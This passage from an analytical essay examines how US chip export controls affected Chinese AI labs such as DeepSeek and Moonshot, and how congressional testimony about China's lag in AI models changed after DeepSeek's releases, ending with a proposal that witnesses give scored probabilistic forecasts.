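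Estimates of DeepSeek's total chip holdings vary widely. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* contrasts the 10,000 A100s that the company acknowledged with Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Patel's consulting firm, SemiAnalysis, later published a breakdown based on anonymous industry sources, listing at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The guess and the breakdown come from the same firm, so they count as one estimate. An H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so for training, the 50,000 chips would be worth about 24,500 H100s.

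Only the H100s would point to smuggling, since Nvidia could never legally sell that chip to China. Some Chinese news reports also claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide this. Nvidia said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, but outsiders can't check either account without purchase records.

V3's design is good evidence that DeepSeek trained it on H800s, as the company says. The industry analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's methods are ideal for chips with slow links. For example, a lab with H100s would have had less reason to limit each token to four machines. But the design doesn't show that DeepSeek had no other chips. Smuggled chips could have helped a great deal with the experiments before V3, which DeepSeek's published chip-hours leave out.

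DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted more chips. When a Chinese interviewer asked in July 2024 whether he planned to raise money, he said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in getting the bans lifted, but he said this five months before DeepSeek released V3, when few people in the West had heard of the company.

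In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese labs might need four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that Liang was describing the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. This seems to misstate Liang's estimate. Allen cites an interview on the Chinese site 36Kr, apparently the same one, but in ChinaTalk's translation Liang's explanation of the fourfold figure doesn't mention chips. The difference matters because a lab can improve its methods without new hardware, and Liang said DeepSeek was trying to do so.

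### Four readings of V3 and R1

Many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. *Deepseek* (2025), from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes the milder claim that they "only delayed, not stopped" innovation in China's AI supply chain. Whether that counts as failure depends on the goal. Rounds wanted a delay, but if the aim was to prevent Chinese labs from training models close to the frontier, the controls failed.

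CSIS blames flaws in the first set of rules and argues that the effects of the corrected rules had yet to appear. DeepSeek's H800s fit this explanation well. If it is right, Chinese labs should have fallen further behind as their chips aged and American labs bought newer ones.

Two growth rates that CSIS takes from Epoch AI allow a rough test. Computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year, and better methods were making each unit of compute three times as effective. Together these multiply to 13.8. Now suppose that a Chinese lab improved its methods just as fast but got no new chips. If ability depends on the product of the two, each year it would cover only

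$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 13.8} \approx 0.42$$

of a year of American progress, and would fall about seven months further behind. Over the 18 months between R1 and Kimi K3, the lag should have grown by about ten months. In fact it grew by one at most, from 4.3 months to between 4.4 and 5.3.

The calculation is crude, but a ten-month difference is too large to be explained by rounding. Chinese labs must have obtained more compute, improved their methods faster than American labs did, or borrowed from American models, and they may well have done all three.

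*Where Are They Now*, an article in the newsletter Eye on China, argues that Chinese labs, denied easy access to Nvidia's chips, made their models more efficient instead, partly by using mixtures of experts. But Google had used that design in 2020 without any shortage of chips. V3's efficiency was also fairly normal for its date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model released 21 months after GPT-4 should need about a seventh of GPT-4's compute to equal it. V3 used about a sixth and was better than GPT-4, so it was probably only somewhat ahead of the trend.

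CSIS likewise considers the size of DeepSeek's gains unsurprising and says the surprise was that they came from a Chinese lab. The controls did shape V3, since the H800's slow links gave DeepSeek a reason to reduce network traffic. But much of that work only made up for the slower links, and a lab with H100s would have gained less from it.

The controls appear to have limited scale and use more than the quality of the best models. A lab can produce one excellent model with a few thousand chips, but it needs many more to run experiments that may fail and to answer users' questions. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice president at Tencent's cloud computing unit, described the shortage of chips and compute as the most severe problem. Wang expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Allen takes this remark to be about adoption.

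Chinese factories could not make up the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei's output would rise from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's would grow faster. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If the quality of Chinese models depended mainly on chips made in China, the lag would surely be much longer than five months.

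In 2026, Liang reportedly went further than he had two years earlier. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of an investor meeting in which he attributed every difference with the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May and the leak to July 23. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic when Yicai reported on them. Liang was also raising money by then, which gave him a reason to stress DeepSeek's lack of compute. Even if the minutes are genuine, he blamed the shortage partly on lower Chinese investment, not only on Washington's limits on buying chips.

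### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how Chinese labs would have done without them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* describes a scenario in which tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips reach China, which then overtakes the United States. That number is hard to believe, since Feith estimates American production for all of 2026 at under seven million B300 equivalents. Allen was more cautious, telling senators it was possible and perhaps likely that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips without the controls.

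Allen also warned against drawing conclusions from simple comparisons. China came to dominate solar cell production and built a very competitive electric car industry without US export controls on either, so Chinese progress under chip controls doesn't show that the controls caused it.

A before-and-after comparison also has no clean starting date, and one that began in October 2022 would miss earlier reactions by Chinese firms. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, and Chinese firms reacted well before the rules reached them. Allen cites a report that the memory chipmaker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on replacing American technology from 2019, when no significant controls applied to YMTC.

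Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H800, to ten Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned in February that this policy would increase China's supply of high-end chips. But by mid-May Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Beijing might have been more willing to buy American chips if Washington had never restricted them, or it might have wanted its own chip industry anyway.

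Purchase records would help show which explanation is right. If most of the chips in Chinese data centers dated from before October 2023, that would support CSIS's argument about the first rules. If many were newer, banned chips, that would suggest enforcement failed.

Comparing labs that use different chips could help too. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* summarizes a report by The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the Blackwell generation that succeeded Hopper. Eye on China describes DeepSeek's V4 as a move to entirely Chinese technology. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind, while K3 was about five months behind on the ECI. A shorter lag for K3 is what one would expect if Nvidia's chips help. But the estimates use different tests, the labs differ in many ways besides their hardware, and it isn't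 clear that DeepSeek used only Chinese chips to train V4 as well as to run it.

### Distillation

Distillation could also explain why the gap was small. A lab that trains on another model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into that model. A lab short of chips could therefore stay close to the frontier even if the controls were hurting it badly.

OpenAI told the House committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models and was disguising its access to them. Later that month, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the labs they accused, and only they can see the account records. In *Nature*,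 DeepSeek had already responded to an earlier version of the charge, denying that it had deliberately added answers from OpenAI's models to V3's training text.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much DeepSeek gained from them. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of V3's training text. But DeepSeek used only a few thousand examples in the first stage of training R1, so a small set of good answers can change how a model behaves.

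R1's reasoning is harder to explain by distillation, because R1-Zero learned by trial and error. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. Distillation probably accounts for some of V3's skill as a general assistant but little of R1's ability in mathematics. A lab that relied on distillation would also have to wait for each new American model, so it better explains how a lab could follow closely than how it could catch up completely.

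The evidence that distillation matters is stronger for later models. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.ai had been counting on outputs from American models to train a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters.

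One anonymous source is weak evidence, and Z.ai could still improve its models. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By early 2026, renting chips over the internet had become what the Institute for Security and Technology called a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. A lab in Beijing could use Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any. A new US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the shipment limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

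Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them.

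DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit of 760. At the limit, the same training would have taken five months instead of two. The limit would therefore have slowed V3 but not prevented it. It is a much tighter constraint on newer models such as K3, which has four times as many parameters.

The rule also covers some obvious workarounds. Linked data centers count as one if they share work over a network, so a lab can't easily split a training run between them. An operator needs a license if it buys chips for other customers and later reassigns those chips to Chinese customers. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

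This tests the controls better than V3 did, because it targets chips that Chinese labs are known to want and apparently depend on. The four readings lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Reading of the controls | What should happen in 2027 if it is right |
|---|---|
| They have failed | Labs find other chips, and neither the lag nor the pace of releases changes much |
| They work after a delay | The lag grows as labs lose access to new chips |
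| They spur efficiency | The lag may grow at first, then shrinks as labs learn to do more with less compute |
| They limit scale and use more than quality | Labs release fewer models and serve fewer users, but the best models stay about as close as before |

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot's usual six months between major models could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all access to overseas compute. The company was also discussing a larger successor to K3 that would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips, OODA Loop reported.

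Longer waits between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose every Moonshot flagship is five months behind at release and falls another month behind each month until the next one. The lag would average eight months with a release every six months, and 11 months with one a year. Releases by other Chinese labs would fill some of the gaps, unless the rule slowed those labs too.

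Moonshot's expectation is hard to reconcile with the view that the controls don't matter, but it is only an expectation. Chinese labs have an interest in making the rule look damaging while the bureau takes public comments, until January 19, 2027. The rental market offers slight independent evidence. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Prices can fall for other reasons, such as new supply.

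Even if the lag grows in 2027, the cause may be hard to identify. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government restricting chips while American labs clamp down on distillation. For example, the person who partly blamed the safeguards for the delay of Z.ai's flagship also said that the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

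## How did testimony about the gap change after DeepSeek?

Witnesses who testified after DeepSeek's releases described a shorter lag, and some were more precise about it. From April 2025 the usual figure was six or seven months, whereas Ding had said "years, not months" in 2023. A few witnesses also named the tests they based their figures on, but the heads of the largest companies stayed vague. Only one of the witnesses below told lawmakers that China's progress had surprised him.

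### The DeepSeek hearing

A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek on April 8, 2025, eleven weeks after R1 came out. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked all four witnesses whether China had already passed the United States and, if not, how close it was. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave the clearest answer. According to the transcript Hendrix and a colleague published, Fist thought the United States was "approximately six months ahead in model capabilities" and perhaps two years ahead in hardware. He said the hardware estimate was based on the most advanced chips China could legally get. He didn't say which models or tests he used for the six-month estimate.

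Allen, who had testified twice in 2023, told the same hearing that V3 and R1 were "broadly equivalent to the global state of the art circa mid-2024". He also put the lag at six months, but only for large language models, where he thought the American lead was strongest. He said the two countries were about even in self-driving cars.

Fist's figure fits the test results. R1 clearly beat o1-preview, which was almost seven months old on the day of the hearing, but didn't quite match o1, which was about four months old. Allen's date fits V3 better than R1. V3 was somewhat better than GPT-4o from May 2024, but no American company was selling a reasoning model like R1 in mid-2024.

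Allen also explained why the lag might not stay short. He said American progress comes in steps, like a staircase, and DeepSeek had caught up on a flat part just before the next step. He hoped export controls would keep China from taking that step. The lag did grow in the second half of 2025, but by summer 2026 it had shrunk to about its earlier length.

Some lawmakers had already changed their assumptions. Before Fist gave his estimate, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, had called the American advantage "a sub-one-year lead", and no witness objected.

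### "Not a huge amount of time"

A month later, on May 8, Senator Ted Cruz asked four technology executives who was winning the AI race and, if it was America, how close China was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that American models were the best in the world. He said it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are", but thought the lead was "not a huge amount of time", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

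The other three answered mostly about their own businesses. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said America was ahead in chips but China was catching up. Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave rents out computing power, said America was ahead in infrastructure but would struggle to get permits and electricity for very large projects. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the two countries were in "a close race" that would probably stay close. He expected the winner to be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

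Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, gave the most precise estimate at the hearing, suggesting to Altman that China was perhaps "two months to six months behind" in language models and a couple of years behind in chips. Altman neither confirmed nor corrected the numbers, but replied that American companies could build a lasting advantage through their products.

Schmitt's range was reasonable, and close to the estimate of three to six months that Recorded Future made the same month. Altman's answer can't be checked this way, because "not a huge amount of time" could mean two months or ten. He also didn't say whether he was counting models that OpenAI had built but not yet released.

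### Anthropic's own tests

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most detailed estimate in testimony to the House committee on China on June 25. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) puts the original R1 and its May 2025 update "about 6 months behind the U.S. frontier at the time of their release". Anthropic had tested both models on hacking challenges, on writing code to speed up another AI model's training, and on biology tasks relevant to pandemic pathogens.

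On the tests Anthropic chose, the original R1 was about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, which put it seven months behind. On the ECI, R1 scored almost ten points higher than that Claude model and was 4.3 months behind o1-preview. The two estimates measure different things, since the ECI includes a lot of mathematics, R1's best subject, while Anthropic's tests were chosen for their relevance to national security.

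Clark's results for the updated R1 suggest a lag of somewhat more than six months. Anthropic's model from October 2024, seven months older, beat it on six of ten hacking challenges. The Anthropic model also sped up the training of another AI model by a median of 26.25 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the updated R1. The exception was a test about biological weapons, where the R1 models outscored Anthropic's newest ones on the hardest questions.

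Outsiders can't repeat these tests because Anthropic keeps them private, and Clark compared R1 only with Anthropic's own models. But the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that open-weight models from this period lagged by six to ten months in hacking, so Clark's estimate is plausible and perhaps slightly low.

Clark put the six-month figure in an addendum to his written statement and left it out of his opening remarks. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked him how close China was to rivaling the leading makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Clark answered "multiple years", according to the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Someone who read only that exchange might think Anthropic still considered Chinese AI years behind.

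### Spring 2026

On April 16, 2026, the same committee heard two more estimates. One came from Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He said in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that Chinese capabilities were "generally considered to be about seven months behind America's". He cited Epoch AI's January report in a footnote and added an ECI chart and a note that the pattern had continued through early April.

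Epoch AI's seven months is an average for 2023 to 2025, not an estimate for April 2026, but it was close to the gap at that time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days after the hearing, was 5 to 6.4 months behind on the ECI, and two weeks later CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* later said that Mahmood "reckoned" the gap was about seven months, a phrase that omits that the number was a three-year average.

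*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) was more cautious. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that the best Chinese models trailed "by several months or more". He based this on "a wide range of industry benchmarks" and included a chart from the testing company Artificial Analysis. His estimate was right, but it had no upper limit, so a lag of three years would also have fitted it.

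In June, Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, gave numbers for the gap in chips but not for the lag in models. He wrote that Nvidia's best chips were "five to eight times more powerful" than Huawei's and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. None of the witnesses gave a range like this for the lag in models, though the Epoch AI report that Mahmood cited gives one of four to 14 months.

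### How the wording changed

The table compares the main statements made in testimony before and after DeepSeek's releases. "Number" means a length of time in months or years. "Measure" means a named test, index or type of test. "Date" means a calendar date, or a model with a known release date, that the comparison is tied to.

| Witness | Statement | Number | Measure | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
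| Schmidt, March 2023 | "not that far ahead" | No | No | No | No |
| Wang, July 2023 | "clearly raced ahead" | No | No | No | No |
| Russell, July 2023 | "copycat systems" | No | No | No | No |
| Ding, September 2023 | "years, not months" | Only "years" | Partly, leaderboards with Chinese prompts | No | No |
| Toner, September 2024 | "far from being poised to overtake" | No | No | No | Partly, said no agreed way to compare models existed |
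| Allen, April 2025 | "circa mid-2024" | Six months | No | Yes | "Broadly" |
| Fist, April 2025 | "approximately six months ahead" | Six months | No | No | "Approximately" |
| Altman, May 2025 | "not a huge amount of time" | No | No | No | "Very hard to say" |
| Smith, May 2025 | "a close race" | No | No | No | "Likely", about the future |
| Clark, June 2025 | "about 6 months behind" | Six months | Yes | Yes | "About" |
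| Mahmood, April 2026 | "about seven months behind" | Seven months | Yes | Yes | "About" |
| Chan, April 2026 | "several months or more" | No | Partly, unnamed benchmarks and a chart | No | "Or more" |
| Feith, June 2026 | None for models | No | No | No | No |

None of the five earlier witnesses gave the gap in months, but four of the eight later ones did. Only Clark and Mahmood gave a number, a measure and a date together. Most of the later witnesses expressed some uncertainty, usually with a single word such as "about", but none gave a probability.

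The later witnesses had some advantages. Lawmakers had called several of the later hearings specifically to discuss China or DeepSeek, while most of the earlier ones were about AI in general. Anthropic could also test R1 directly. Ding and Russell could have been more exact about which models they meant, but in 2023 there was no index like the ECI that they could have used to look up the lag.

### Who admitted a change of view

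Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opened his testimony at the DeepSeek hearing by saying he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up, according to Hendrix's transcript. He recalled telling Congress's Joint Economic Committee ten months earlier that American AI companies were "firmly in the driver's seat" and did not yet have to worry about a Chinese surprise.

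Thierer also described how opinion had swung back and forth. Before ChatGPT, he said, "we all thought China was in the lead". ChatGPT then put the United States clearly ahead, and by 2025 the race was neck and neck. He thought that China's stated ambitions should perhaps have prepared people for DeepSeek, but he didn't mention the more direct evidence of DeepSeek's V2, which roughly matched GPT-4 and had come out about a month before his earlier testimony. Fist similarly said that DeepSeek shouldn't have surprised policymakers, because the research was available.

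Thierer's admission gave lawmakers a chance to ask what had misled him, but Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's chairman, asked him about state AI laws, and Brian Babin, chairman of the full committee, asked whether V3 had really cost $5.6 million. Subramanyam, Cruz and Schmitt raised the size of the gap without mentioning "years, not months" or any other earlier estimate.

They also heard from few of the earlier witnesses. Schmidt, Wang, Russell, Ding and Toner did not sit on any of the three 2025 panels. Allen did, but he had no 2023 estimate of the lag to correct.

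Altman did explain a change of view, but it was about regulation. In 2023 he welcomed calls for AI rules. Two years later he told senators that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

### What a large or small gap is worth

A small gap helps companies argue for lighter rules, because even a short delay might then cost the United States its lead. Altman told Cruz that requiring government approval before releasing AI models would be "disastrous". Smith's definition of the race suited Microsoft, which sells worldwide. He wanted to scrap limits on chip exports that he thought signaled to 120 countries that they couldn't rely on American suppliers. Su, whose company sells AI chips abroad, said that "even if you don't have the best chips, you can get a lot done". That may well be true, but it also makes restricting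 chip sales look less useful.

Supporters of tighter export controls can cite a gap of any size to make their case. Clark and Fist put China only six months behind, which makes controls seem urgent. Feith argued that a large and growing gap in chips showed the controls were working. A lag of about five months in models would have supported that argument less well, and he didn't mention one. Chan drew the opposite lesson from a short lag, noting that Chinese labs had stayed close despite the controls.

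Mahmood argued that the lag was too consistent to come from independent innovation and that distillation would explain it. But a lag that ranges from four to 14 months is not very consistent, and labs that learn from published American research would also tend to stay a few months behind.

A witness's interests are therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate is too high or too low. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but it also had the staff and private tests to examine R1 closely. Lawmakers sometimes asked about funding. Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat on the DeepSeek panel, asked Allen who funded CSIS, and he said that about 10 percent came from the US government and the rest from philanthropists and companies. She would have learned more about his six-month estimate by asking which tests it was based on.

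### An answer that could be scored

Altman's "not a huge amount of time" could have been a forecast that someone could later check. He might have said:

"The best American model on sale is o3, which came out on April 16, 2025. I think there is an 80 percent chance that the first Chinese model to outscore it on the Epoch Capabilities Index will come out four to 14 months after that date, between mid-August 2025 and mid-June 2026."

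The range is based on earlier gaps, since Chinese labs had taken about 14 months to match GPT-4 and about four to match GPT-4o and o1-preview. Altman would have had to name a fixed list of tests because Epoch AI didn't launch its index until later in 2025, but we can use the index to check how such a forecast would have turned out. Kimi K2.5 appears to have been the first Chinese model to outscore o3. It came out on January 27, 2026, a little over nine months after o3, so the forecast would have been right.

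The measured lag depends on whether a Chinese model has to outscore o3 or only come close to it. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of o3 on December 1, 2025, so if a near tie had counted as a match, the lag would have been seven and a half months. The forecast would have been right under either rule, but a narrower range might not have been, so a witness should say in advance whether a near tie counts.

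The probability makes it possible to penalize overconfidence. A common method is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. At 99 percent, the scores are 0.0001 and 0.98, so a witness who pretends to be certain gains very little by being right and loses a lot by being wrong. Saying 50 percent always scores 0.25.

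One correct forecast proves little. If a committee collected ten forecasts, each made with 80 percent confidence, about eight should come true. The committee would also have to reject ranges so wide that they could hardly be wrong, such as one month to ten years.

An answer like this takes less than half a minute to read aloud, and a witness who needs time to work out the numbers can send it later. At the House Select Committee on the CCP's June 2025 hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, ran out of time while asking about international limits on military AI and told Clark to answer in writing. He could have asked for an estimate of China's lag the same way.
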